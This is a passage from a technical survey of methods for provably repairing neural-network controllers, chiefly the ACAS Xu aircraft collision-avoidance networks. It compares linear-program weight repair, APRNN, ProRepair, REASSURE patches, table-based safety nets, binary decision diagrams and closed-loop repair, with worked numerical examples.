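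The output layer is much easier to repair because no ReLU follows it. Each score is a linear function of the unknown weights, so a condition such as "strong right scores lower than COC" is a linear inequality. Minimising a linear quantity subject to such inequalities is a linear program, and standard software solves even large ones quickly.

### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur make every layer as easy as the output layer by splitting the two jobs that a weight does. Their decoupled network holds two copies of the original weights:

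- The activation copy never changes. It runs on each input as before, and its only purpose is to determine which units are on.
- The value copy computes the output. Each of its units passes on its own sum if its twin in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero if the twin is off.

Before the repair, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original. The repair changes only the value copy. The activation copy still determines which units are on, so the borders of the linear regions cannot move. At any fixed input, the output is therefore a linear function of the changes to one layer. Changing two layers at once would break this linearity, because the output would contain products of two unknowns.

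### Solving for two points

The small network from earlier has units A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 1), and its output is B − A. It gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second.

Let a be the change to the weight in unit A, b the change to the weight in unit B, and c the change to B's bias. At 0.5 only A is on, and at 1.5 both units are on, so the decoupled network gives:

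- at x = 0.5: *−0.5 − 0.5a*
- at x = 1.5: *−1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c*

The requirements then become:

- *0.6 ≤ a ≤ 1*
- *0.8 ≤ −1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 1*

To minimize the total change, |a| + |b| + |c|, we set a = 0.6, the smallest value the first line allows. This lowers the second output by 0.9, so b and c together have to contribute 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A unit of b contributes 1.5 and a unit of c only 1, so the smallest change is b = 1.7 / 1.5 ≈ 1.133 and c = 0. The total change is about 1.733, and the new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

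Both outputs lie exactly on the edge of what the requirement allows. This is typical of minimal repairs, since the solver finds the smallest change that meets the requirement. A developer who plans to round the weights can tighten the requirement first to leave a margin.

For a real network, the program has one unknown for each weight and bias in the chosen layer. An ACAS Xu network has 255 in the output layer and 2,550 in each hidden layer after the first. If the solver finds no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network meets the requirement, though a change to another layer might.

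With the borders fixed, the functions on either side of a border can change separately, so they may no longer meet. In the repaired example, the output jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it, where the original output had no jump. Such a jump would be a drawback in a collision-avoidance network, since Julian and colleagues thought continuity was one reason the 2016 network did better than its table.

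### From points to whole polygons

Most safety properties cover infinitely many inputs, but the solver can work with a finite list of corners because the borders of the linear regions stay fixed. Inside one region, the output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the region's corners. If the outputs at all the corners satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does the output at every point in the region.

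Suppose the small network must give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 cuts this interval into a left piece with corners at 0.5 and 1 and a right piece with corners at 1 and 1.5. The point x = 1 counts twice because the output may differ on the two sides. The condition at 0.5 requires a to be at least −0.2, and the condition at 1 from the left requires it to be at most −0.2, so a must be −0.2. With b and c at zero, the two corners of the right piece also pass, with outputs of −0.8 and −0.7, so these four checks prove the requirement for the whole interval.

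The same argument works in any number of dimensions, but the number of regions grows quickly as dimensions are added. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results showing roughly mⁿ regions for a network with m units and an n-dimensional set of inputs. For 300 units, this gives about 90,000 regions in two dimensions and 2.4 trillion in five. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repair flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space.

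### Ten slices of N(2,9)

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on the same ten slices, all with violations of property 8, that they had used for fine-tuning. The slices had more than 150,000 corners. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 to find the regions and 7.0 to solve the linear program, and it provably corrected every point on the ten slices. It introduced no errors among the 5,466 sampled points that the old network had handled correctly. It also corrected 5,176 (94.69%) of 5,466 counterexamples from other slices. Fine-tuning had corrected slightly more of these counterexamples, but it had made 650 correct points wrong and left errors in the ten slices.

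The repaired network still violates property 8, as the 290 remaining counterexamples show, and a verifier would return SAT. The proof covers only the slices, which have no volume in a five-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen encounter has no chance of lying on one.

Like the fine-tuning test, the repair enforced the stricter standard that each corner must get whichever of clear of conflict (COC) and weak left the old network had preferred. The method needs this standard because a linear program requires all its inequalities to hold at once, so it cannot express the looser condition that either advisory is acceptable.

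This choice needs care when different advisories score best at different corners of a region. Suppose, using invented numbers where the lowest score is best, that COC scores 1, weak left 9 and weak right 3 at one corner, while COC scores 9, weak left 1 and weak right 3 at another. Both corners satisfy property 8. Halfway between them, however, COC and weak left both score 5 and weak right still scores 3, so the network advises weak right, which the property forbids. The guarantee therefore holds only if all corners of a region share the same required advisory, or if the method splits such regions where the best-scoring advisory changes.

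The solver could repair only the output layer. For every other layer, it proved that no change would meet the stricter requirement, though a different choice between COC and weak left might have been feasible. The reduction to corners made the repair of N(2,9) possible. Decoupling was not needed, because when only the output layer changes, the two copies agree on everything before it, and the repaired network is an ordinary one with new output weights. It has no jumps, and any verifier can check it.

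### Keeping one set of weights

A repair to an earlier layer does need both copies while the network is running. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) found that this raised the time for a small digit-recognition network to process 10,000 images from 0.2 to 0.35 seconds. Their method, APRNN, keeps the ordinary network structure and changes only its parameters. Thakur is an author of both papers.

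For each point, APRNN specifies in advance whether each unit will be on or off and adds an inequality to the linear program to keep the unit in that state. If the new weights satisfy these inequalities, the output is the linear function assumed in the program.

In the two-point example, B must stay off at x = 0.5, so 0.5b + c ≤ 0.5. The decoupled solution, with b = 1.133 and c = 0, breaks this condition. An ordinary unit B would already be on at 0.5, and the output there would be −0.73, outside the required range. If the same three numbers may change, the smallest total change that meets all the conditions is 1.9, with a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The table compares the results.

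| Input x | Original | Decoupled repair | The same weights in an ordinary network | Ordinary network with the extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.80 |
| just below 1 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| just above 1 | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The repair in the last column needs a slightly larger weight change but has no jump. It also moves the border of B from 1 to 0.5, which a decoupled repair cannot do. Moving a border is sometimes necessary. If three points lie in the same region and no single linear function fits their required outputs, no decoupled repair exists, but APRNN can succeed by choosing unit states that put a border between the points.

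To repair a box of inputs, APRNN requires every unit to be in the same state at all the box's corners. The whole box then lies inside one linear region of the new network, so checking the corners is enough. A five-dimensional box has only 32 corners, so the method can handle full five-dimensional boxes without listing the regions of the old network. But the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. On the digit network, repairing a 16-dimensional box with 65,536 corners took more than three and a half hours.

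Few boxes initially lie inside a single region, so APRNN works through the network in several passes. The early passes change the first layers just enough to bring each box into one region, and the last pass corrects the outputs. Each pass changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. This never multiplies two unknowns, because biases are only added.

### What APRNN did to N(2,9)

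Tao and colleagues ran two tests on N(2,9), using the five properties that apply to it (1, 2, 3, 4 and 8). In the first, they repaired the network on 24 small boxes that contained violations, and also required it to give a single advisory throughout each box. The repair took 56 seconds. They then checked the repaired network on 169,625 violating points outside the boxes, and it was right on all of them.

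They also checked 283,772,487 points on which the old network had satisfied the properties. The new one violated a property on 0.60% of them, or about 1.7 million points, ten times as many as the violations the repair had removed outside the boxes. For comparison, they ran the decoupled method (PRDNN) on 1,368 points sampled from the same boxes. It took 848 seconds, corrected 92.58% of the outside violations and introduced violations at 0.45% of the correct points, or nearly 1.3 million. By this count, both repairs left N(2,9) with far more violations than it had before.

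The second test avoided this problem by covering the whole region of each of the five properties. Tao and colleagues cut the regions into 230 boxes, and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. APRNN repaired the network on all 27,600 simplices in 102 seconds, so the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties.

Tao and colleagues call the repaired network "provably safe", but the proof covers only the regions of the five properties, about 0.13% of the network's inputs. They do not report how much the advisories changed outside those regions, or how often the repair replaced one permitted advisory with another inside them.

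There is reason to expect large changes inside the regions. Each unit has to keep one state throughout a simplex, so it can switch only at the faces between simplices. The easiest way to meet this condition is probably for most units to stop switching within a property's region, which would leave the network close to a single linear function there. All five properties except property 1 also allow a choice of outputs. Since APRNN requires conditions that all hold at once, it must have enforced something stricter than those four properties, as the slice repair did for property 8.

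### Correcting the early layers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* that repair methods based on linear programs change the wrong layers. These methods mostly change the last few layers, because a change to an early layer can switch units on or off in all the layers after it. Making the whole correction in the last layers may require drastic changes there. Their method, ProRepair, leaves the last layers as they are and corrects the features, which are the numbers that the early layers pass on to them.

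For one wrong input, ProRepair first looks for a target. It draws a small box around the input's current features and computes a lower bound on how well the last layers satisfy the requirement anywhere in the box. If the bound is negative, it moves the centre of the box to the corner with the largest expected improvement and tries again.

In an invented example, the output is correct when the difference between two features, h₁ − h₂, is at least zero. The input that gives a wrong output has features 0.3 and 0.6, and the box around them extends 0.1 in each direction. The difference is −0.3 at the centre of the box, and its lowest value in the box is −0.5. Moving the centre to the box's best corner raises both values by 0.2. After three moves the centre is at 0.6 and 0.3, and the lowest value is 0.1, so the whole box is safe. ProRepair then trains the early layers until the input's features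 are close to that centre. Aiming for the centre works better than aiming for the nearest point of the box, because the training signal would weaken as the features approached the box's surface.

For a property that covers a region, ProRepair adds a loop:

1. Compute bounds on the network's outputs over the region, and use them to guess the worst input.
2. If that input is a real counterexample, correct it as above.
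3. Compute the bounds again with the new weights. If they prove the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, cut each unproved piece in half and repeat. The cut goes through the input whose width and influence on the output are together largest.

Splitting the input region into pieces helps because the bounds are loose over a large region and tighten as it shrinks. The choice of which input to cut also affects the results. When Ma and colleagues always cut the widest input, the method repaired two fewer networks and needed more than twice as many pieces.

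Although ProRepair is compared with linear programs, it is closer to the counterexample loop, because it trains by gradient steps and its guarantee comes from the verification at the end. It does not look for the smallest change, and its failure to find a repair does not show that none exists.

### Thirty-six networks and one doubtful property

Ma and colleagues used ProRepair to repair property 2 in the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. It repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds for each, while APRNN repaired 8.

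Ma and colleagues probably did not test property 2 as Katz and colleagues wrote it. Their appendix requires COC to have the lowest score, which makes it the best advisory, whereas the original only forbids it from being the worst. Li and colleagues misread the property in a similar way, but probably only in their description. Ma and colleagues seem to have used the misreading in their experiment, because ProRepair accepts only sets of conditions that must all hold. It can therefore express "COC scores lower than each of the others" but not "at least one other advisory scores higher than COC". They also count 36 violations, although N(3,3) satisfies the original property.

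The stricter version implies the original except when all five scores tie, so ProRepair's 36 successes still count. The comparison with APRNN is less certain. APRNN fails on N(2,9) in this test, although Tao and colleagues had used it to repair that network for property 2 and four others at once. The two tests may have used different properties, and they had different setups. Ma and colleagues gave APRNN a little over 500 pieces rather than 27,600, and limited each weight change to 5.

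They did not measure what else changed in the 36 networks. They said this was because the original training and test data are not public, but they could have used sampled inputs instead. The missing measurement matters more for ProRepair than for a repair of the output layer, because changing early weights can move borders throughout the input space.

### Whether the smallest weight change is the smallest change in behaviour

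The smallest repair does not always best preserve behaviour that was already correct, although Sotoudeh and Thakur say that minimality helps to do so. In the two-point example, the smallest decoupled repair has a total weight change of 1.73 and moves the output by as much as 1.07 between x = 0 and x = 2. Setting a = 0.6, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8 also meets both requirements. Its total weight change is larger, at 2.0, but it never moves the output by more than 0.8.

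The two measures differ because the effect of a weight depends on what it multiplies. Even a large change to a weight affects few inputs if the weight multiplies the output of a rarely active unit, whereas a small change affects nearly all inputs if the unit is usually active. The total also depends on how the developer measures the size of a change. If the aim in the example were to minimize the largest single change, the solver would return b = c = 0.68, which gives a different network.

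The experiments with larger networks support the same conclusion. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit-recognition network along 100 lines of increasingly foggy images, the smallest repair of the second layer lost 2.4% accuracy on clean images, while the smallest repair of the third layer lost 5.9%. Fine-tuning lost 31.4% with one learning rate but only 3.2% with another, so with good settings it preserved more accuracy than the smallest repair of the third layer. On photographs, repairs to later layers did less damage than repairs to earlier ones, the reverse of the result on digits.

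Ma and colleagues found much larger losses of accuracy when they repaired image classifiers that an attacker had trained to respond to a hidden trigger. On one traffic-sign network with about 98% accuracy, the minimal repairs corrected all 50 chosen images but left overall accuracy between 5% and 23%. On some other networks the loss was about one percentage point. To save memory, Ma and colleagues let the linear programs change only part of a layer in these large networks, which may have made the changes bigger than necessary. But the minimal repairs also lost more accuracy than ProRepair, which doesn't try to keep the weight change small, on small digit networks. On one of them, average accuracy over 15 kinds of image corruption fell from 96.3% to 93.8% with PRDNN, 93.4% with APRNN and 95.6% with ProRepair.

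Tao and colleagues are more careful, and call small changes a proxy for low drawdown. APRNN also minimises the change in the scores at the corners it repairs, which is closer to the aim of low drawdown but covers only those corners. Preferring small changes probably helps on average, as the comparison with badly tuned fine-tuning suggests, but it does not guarantee that a particular property will survive. In the tests by Yang, Chi and colleagues, PRDNN's minimal repairs broke properties 3 and 4 on most of the five networks. To keep property 3, a developer has to include its region in the linear program as a requirement, as Tao and colleagues did in their second test.

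## Repairs that leave the original weights alone

Retraining and solving for new weights both change the network, and changing one weight can move region borders that are far from the fault. A developer can instead keep the trained network and add a component that overrides its output for chosen inputs. Where the component is inactive, the output doesn't change, so earlier proofs about those inputs still hold.

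### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a small second network for each linear region that contains a fault. Their method, REASSURE, builds this patch in four steps:

1. Find the region. For the faulty input, note which units are active. As long as this pattern stays the same, each unit's sum is a linear function of the inputs, so "this unit keeps its state" is a linear inequality. Together these inequalities, written aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, define the region R.
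2. Find the correction. Inside R the network f is linear, so a linear function p(x) = cx + d can correct it. A linear program finds the p that makes f(x) + p(x) acceptable throughout R and has the smallest possible maximum size there.
3. Build a switch that is on in R and off elsewhere. Each border gets a ramp, *r(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)*, which is 1 when z is zero or more, 0 when z is −1/γ or less, and slopes in between. The developer chooses γ, which sets the steepness. For n borders, the switch is *g(x) = ReLU(r(b₁ − a₁x) + … + r(bₙ − aₙx) − n + 1)*.
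4. Combine the two and add the result to the network's output. With K at least as large as p ever gets over the whole input space, the patch is *h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)*.

Inside R all the ramps are 1, so g is 1, the two K terms cancel and h equals p. Where any ramp is 0, g is 0. The input to each ReLU then contains −K, which is large enough to make that input negative, so both ReLUs output 0 and h is 0.

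The small network from earlier outputs −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for x between 1 and 2. Suppose its output must be at least −0.8 for x between 1 and 2. The smallest correction is the constant 0.2, so K is 0.2 and the patch simplifies to 0.2·g(x). With γ at 10, the switch g(x) rises from 0 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1. The output at x = 0.95 changes from −0.95 to −0.85, and the output doesn't change where x is 0.9 or less.

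A patch exists for any faulty region, because p can always cancel the region's linear function and replace it with a constant, acceptable output. Solving for new weights in a single layer is not guaranteed to work, and on N(2,9) it worked only for the output layer. The patched network also stays continuous, whereas a decoupled repair can introduce jumps. But like the linear-program repairs, REASSURE requires a single advisory for each region, so for property 8 the developer has to choose either clear of conflict (COC) or weak left in each one.

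### How far a patch reaches

The sloping band around R is needed to keep the network continuous. Within the band, the output can change by as much as the full correction, and the band's width is proportional to 1/γ. Fu and Li prove that if γ is large enough, regions that do not touch R keep exactly their old outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement under repair still meet it.

They leave calculating how large γ has to be to future work, and too small a value can break a proved property. Before the patch, the small network's output was at most −0.7 for every x from 0.75 to 0.9. With γ at 10, the patch is zero throughout that range, so the property still holds. With γ at 2, the slope starts at x = 0.5. The patch then adds 0.1 at x = 0.75, raising the output to −0.65, which violates the property.

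The guarantee for neighbouring regions also covers only the requirement under repair. For any other property, the developer can check whether the patch could affect the network's outputs in that property's region. The patch can be nonzero only at inputs that satisfy every inequality aᵢx ≤ bᵢ + 1/γ. If a linear program finds no such input in the region, the outputs there are unchanged and the old proof still holds. On N(2,9), patches confined to the region of property 8 should pass this check easily for properties 1, 3 and 4, because those properties concern intruders with a very different bearing or speed.

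Fu and Li's worked example shows why a final check is worthwhile. They require an output between 0 and 2, but their patch gives −0.3 at the input (0.2, 0.4), a corner of the repaired region. A correct linear program would have ruled out this patch, so the error is probably in the example and not in the method.

Where two faulty regions share a border, both switches are fully on, so the two corrections would add up. Fu and Li therefore apply the first correction to all the faulty regions together, then add the difference between the second and first corrections to all but the first region, and so on.

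The number of parameters in a patch is roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of borders its region has. Fu and Li measured this on a HorizontalCAS network with three inputs. Each region started with 125 inequalities, but only 3.28 on average were needed to define it. A patch had 66 parameters on average, so the 87 patches in their test would add about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000.

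Larger failures would take far more parameters to patch. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples in 5,259 to 49,428 regions of each faulty vertical network. At 66 parameters per region, patching them would add between about 350,000 and 3.3 million parameters to one network. For image classifiers, Fu and Li save parameters by starting the patch at a hidden layer that is narrower than the input, although the change is then no longer confined to one part of the input space. This would probably not help an ACAS Xu network, because it has only five inputs and each hidden layer has 50 units.

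### Eighty-seven patches on HorizontalCAS

The requirement in this test, which resembles property 5, is that the network must advise strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Fu and Li found 87 faulty linear regions. To look for side effects, they took 79 regions in which the network correctly advised strong left for an intruder from the right, and counted how many became faulty after repair. They compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled repair, applied to the first hidden layer. Agreement here is measured against the training data, and was 97.9% before repair.

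| Regions repaired | Agreement, REASSURE | Agreement, decoupled repair | Mirror regions broken, REASSURE | Mirror regions broken, decoupled repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 0% | 4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.1% | 0% | 8% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% | 0% | 8% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods corrected every region they were given. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds for all 87, and the decoupled method took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing the regions' corners. When the decoupled method changed the last layer instead, 66% of the mirror regions became faulty. On N(2,9), an output-layer repair by the same method caused no drawdown, so the damage from a small weight change varies greatly between networks and requirements.

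The mirror regions are an easy test for REASSURE because they lie on the other side of the aircraft, where the patches are zero by design. Overall agreement with the table is more informative, and it fell slightly below its starting value after the last 37 patches. This suggests that the table does not advise strong right everywhere in the regions those patches repair. A patch enforces the written requirement even where the table conflicts with it.

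### Keeping the table where the network cannot be trusted

A safety net supplements the network with entries from the original table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed the design for ACAS Xu in 2021, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarises their results. They compared the network with the table box by box, as described earlier. They first used DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes outer bounds on a network's outputs, and then ran slower solvers on the boxes it left undecided. If they still couldn't prove that the network agreed with the table on a box, they stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system first looks for the current input in the stored boxes and runs the network only if it finds no match.

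Their test fixed τ at zero and the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions.

| Network layers | Agreement with the table | Stored table entries | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units in each layer | 95.4% | 162 kB | about 122 MB |
| Narrowing from layer to layer | 95.8% | 39 kB | about 218 MB |

The 122 MB is hard to explain. A network with six hidden layers of 50 units takes up about 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. All 45 of the earlier prototypes fit in 3 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* attributes the size to large networks trained to reproduce the scores, but the prototypes also reproduce scores and have layers of the same width. The file format may be bulky, there may be many more networks, or the unit may be wrong.

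The stored entries are small partly because the test fixed three of the seven variables. Boniol and colleagues cite a 2023 thesis in which Clavière fixed only one variable, and the network and its safety net together needed about 65 MB.

### Safety nets for the open-source systems

The 2026 study built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and for its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories. Instead of checking boxes, the program runs the network at every grid point in the table and stores the points where the network gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so the combined system always gives the table's advisory for the rounded input.

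The researchers trained the networks only to name the best advisory. In small networks, this cut the typical share of points that needed storing by at least a factor of ten compared with training on the scores. They deliberately trained and tested on the whole table, because the network has to memorise a finite list and never meets an input outside it. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. (A MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

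| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Network parameters | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Mean time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The horizontal system needs more memory than the prototypes' 3 MB because its layers are twice as wide and it also stores table entries. In the vertical system, about 800,000 stored points take up nearly all the memory, at roughly 280 bytes each. Storing each point in 17 bytes would, by the study's estimate, shrink the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

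The study's reported reductions in size, almost a thousandfold and slightly more than tenfold, are relative to the 4 GiB of memory that a full ACAS X table needs. HorizontalCAS is a much smaller problem because it fixes both aircraft's speeds. Its 40 tables have 2.15 million states in total, so a list of only the best advisory for each state, at one byte per state, would take about 2.2 MB. The same list for the vertical tables would take about 36 MB. Both safety nets are larger than the lists of advisories they reproduce.

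The horizontal result also does not show that a full-scale safety net would fit. According to the study, the full operating range of ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states for each network, and the study's own figures do not predict production sizes. If 0.35% of those states needed storing at 13 bytes each, one network's entries would take 55 MB. Forty networks would need 2.2 GB, about as much as the table that neural compression was meant to replace.

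A safety net of this kind also discards the scores that ACAS Xu needs when its sensor readings fit more than one state. Matching the best advisory exactly at each grid point therefore does not reproduce the whole system.

### What a change to the network requires

The stored entries match the errors of one set of weights. A retrained or rounded network may make new errors at points with no stored entry, so the check has to run again over the whole grid. At the speeds above, this takes about a second for a HorizontalCAS network and three minutes for a VerticalCAS network. An ACAS Xu network has about 9 million grid points. If the safety net uses boxes instead of points, there are about 7 million boxes, and each needs a verifier query instead of a single network run.

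The entries for the other networks stay valid. Old entries that the new network no longer needs are harmless, since they still return the table's advisory, but removing them saves memory. When the table is updated, every network whose part of it changed needs a new check. Moving to different hardware also requires a new check, because small differences in arithmetic can change the advisory where two scores are nearly equal.

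Unlike a repair, this process always succeeds, although a badly damaged network needs a larger store. In the grid-point version, the combined system behaves exactly as it did before the network was changed, because it still gives the table's advisory at every grid point. Any open-loop or closed-loop proof about the rounded system therefore still holds. The box version gives a weaker assurance, since a changed network could give a different advisory in a box where the table allows more than one.

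### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by compressing the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. Suppose an invented rule requires a turn if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or approaching. A full decision tree for these three questions has seven question points. A diagram that starts with "near?" needs only three, because a "no" means no turn and a "yes" leaves at most two more questions. The order "ahead?", "near?", "approaching?" needs four, so the order of the questions affects the diagram's size.

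Each previous advisory has its own table. Boniol and colleagues number the values of the other six variables and write each state as 30 bits, with six each for distance and the two angles and four each for τ and the two speeds. They use Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this coding lets more of the diagram merge.

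Boniol and colleagues build one diagram for each of the five advisories, confirm that every state belongs to exactly one, and drop the largest, since any state outside the other four must belong to it. Software then searches for a better order of questions. For the table used after a strong right advisory, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The search put the questions about τ near the end, which they take as a sign that τ has little influence on the advisory. They suggest that splitting the neural networks by τ may have been a poor choice.

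The result is about 1.5 million lines of C code, which they checked against every table entry. The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or 11.9 MB in total, while each original table takes up 944 MB. The 45 neural networks take up about 2.4 MB in total. However, the five networks that Boniol and colleagues tested disagree with the table in 30% to 43% of the states where the table's advisory is a turn, and a safety net would have to store all of those states.

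The diagrams are also faster. On a desktop computer, an average decision took 0.45 microseconds with a diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the table. On four small embedded boards, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514. The slowest diagram evaluation on these boards took 5.8 milliseconds, far below the one second between decisions. On a programmable chip, the slowest evaluation took 2.2 microseconds, but the diagram filled more than 70% of the chip's memory.

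Some of the timed network runs probably did not evaluate the network at all. The fastest run on the desktop took 0.009 microseconds, which is too short for the 13,000 multiplications in one of these networks. Skipped evaluations would make the networks look faster than they are, so they do not weaken the case for the diagrams.

Like the 2026 safety nets, the diagrams keep only the winning advisory. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder before choosing an advisory, so the diagrams, which don't store the scores, can handle only one intruder. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

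### Choosing the patch from closed-loop failures

REASSURE and safety nets correct individual outputs, but a collision may result from an output given long before it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. ReachECO follows whole runs to find the decisions to patch. They tested it on cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car steering around obstacles, but not on aircraft collision avoidance.

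The controllers are also different, because they are logic circuits built from lookup tables with six one-bit inputs each. Each controller divides the possible states into box-shaped cells and takes the same action throughout a cell, so a verifier does not have to track linear regions.

In the cruise-control test, a car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared relative to the car ahead, which is unrealistically hard. If it closes at 40 metres per second, it needs 8 metres to avoid a crash. At 7 metres it has not crashed yet, but no action can save it, so the repair has to change an earlier decision. ReachECO finds that decision as follows:

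1. Follow sets of states forward from the starting states, using outer bounds on where the controller's actions could lead.
2. If a set leads to an unsafe state, look for a different action that leaves a safe continuation from every state that could follow.
3. If no such action exists, go back one decision and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Choose one action for each cell that satisfies all the conditions found so far, keep close to the original controller, and resume the forward search from the earliest step affected.

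The process ends with a proof when the search reaches a fixed time limit or the set of reachable states stops growing. It can also end without a repair. The patch adds a stored correction in the chosen cells and zero everywhere else. It doesn't need a sloping band like REASSURE's, because these controllers already jump between actions at cell borders.

Before repair, the five cruise-control controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for unlimited time from the chosen starting states. On average, the repairs changed the controller's action in 12.6% of states. Each patch used about 211 lookup tables, compared with 256 in the original controller's two main layers, so a patch can nearly double the circuit's size. The largest docking repair took 1.1 hours and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, but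 its patch needed about 6,400 lookup tables, three times as many as the controller's main layers.

The search grows quickly with the number of steps it looks ahead. When the starting distance in the cruise-control test was up to 100 metres, Kresse and colleagues could no longer try 11 different actions at each step, so they allowed only full braking as the alternative. When they supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the search never had to look far ahead. The repair then took two seconds and changed 8.2% of states.

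Kresse and colleagues also used REASSURE on an ordinary ReLU network for the same task. The repair changed the output in only 1.2% of states, but it took 88 seconds and added 2,350 parameters. The network was safer than most of the logic circuits before the repair, so the comparison with them is uneven. Kresse and colleagues could not certify the patched network because their verifier did not support a network with a patch running beside it. A developer may therefore need a different verifier after a repair, even when the original weights stay the same.

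ReachECO could in principle work on the rounded version of ACAS Xu that Bak and Tran analysed, since rounding gives each grid cell a single advisory. But the encounters they found last about one to three minutes, with a decision every second and five possible advisories, so a search without good knowledge of which collisions are unavoidable would probably be far too slow.

### Which approach leaves least to prove

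| Approach | Where it can change the original output | Added or total memory | Time per decision | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | faulty regions and a thin band around them | 66 parameters per region on HorizontalCAS | not reported | that γ is large enough, and properties close to a patch |
| Safety net | points or boxes with stored entries | 4.76 MiB in total for HorizontalCAS | 20 microseconds | that the table itself is safe |
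| Decision diagrams | replace the network everywhere | 11.9 MB in total for ACAS Xu | 0.45 microseconds on a desktop | that the table itself is safe, also with several intruders |
| ReachECO | chosen cells only | about 211 lookup tables for cruise control | not reported | safety from other starting states |

The memory figures come from systems of very different sizes, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. Only the decision diagrams cover the full horizontal tables that Boniol and colleagues used.

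To repair N(2,9)'s failure on property 8 with REASSURE, a developer would have to list the faulty linear regions in five dimensions, choose between COC and weak left in each, and then verify the property again. A grid-point safety net would instead make the combined system give the table's advisory at every grid point. The table satisfies property 8, so a system that rounds its inputs to the grid would satisfy it too, except perhaps for inputs so close to the edge of the property's region that they round to a point outside it. A decision diagram would give the same result without the network. If memory is the only reason for using a neural network, and the system needs only the winning advisory, the diagram is the better choice.

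## Preserving or rebuilding the proofs after a change

A developer who changes a network's weights can either restrict the change so that the proved properties stay true, or change the weights freely and prove the properties again, using the old proof to save time. A restriction can rule out the repair the developer wanted. Proving the properties again allows any change, but the developer may find that a property no longer holds.

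### Repair that must not break what works

Lu and colleagues state the first approach as an optimisation problem, Repair with Preservation. It concerns closed-loop behaviour. A starting state counts as a success if the controller completes its task from there. If S is the set of successful starting states for the old controller and S′ the set for the new one, the problem is:

*make S′ as large as possible, while S′ still contains all of S.*

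A solution always exists because the old controller meets the condition. There may be no better solution, since a controller of fixed size may be unable to succeed from some starting states without failing from others.

No program can simulate every starting state, so Lu and colleagues cut the starting states into small regions and sort them into three groups:

- In a proved region, a verifier has shown that the controller succeeds from every state.
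- In a failing region, at least one of 100 sampled states leads to failure.
- In an undecided region, no sample fails but the verifier cannot find a proof.

The ISAR (Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair) algorithm protects the proved regions and tries to repair the failing ones. It neither protects nor repairs the undecided ones. It needs a margin for each simulated run that is positive if the run succeeds and negative if it fails. One test case is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The margin in this case is the smallest distance to either limit during the run.

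ISAR works as follows:

1. Choose the failing region with the highest total margin, which is probably the easiest to repair.
2. Add a small random number to every weight, then simulate the region's failing samples and all the samples from protected regions.
3. Calculate a score, which is the average margin of the failing samples plus the average logarithm of the protected samples' margins.
4. Reject the new weights if any protected sample now fails. Otherwise accept them if the score rises, and sometimes even if it falls. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times.
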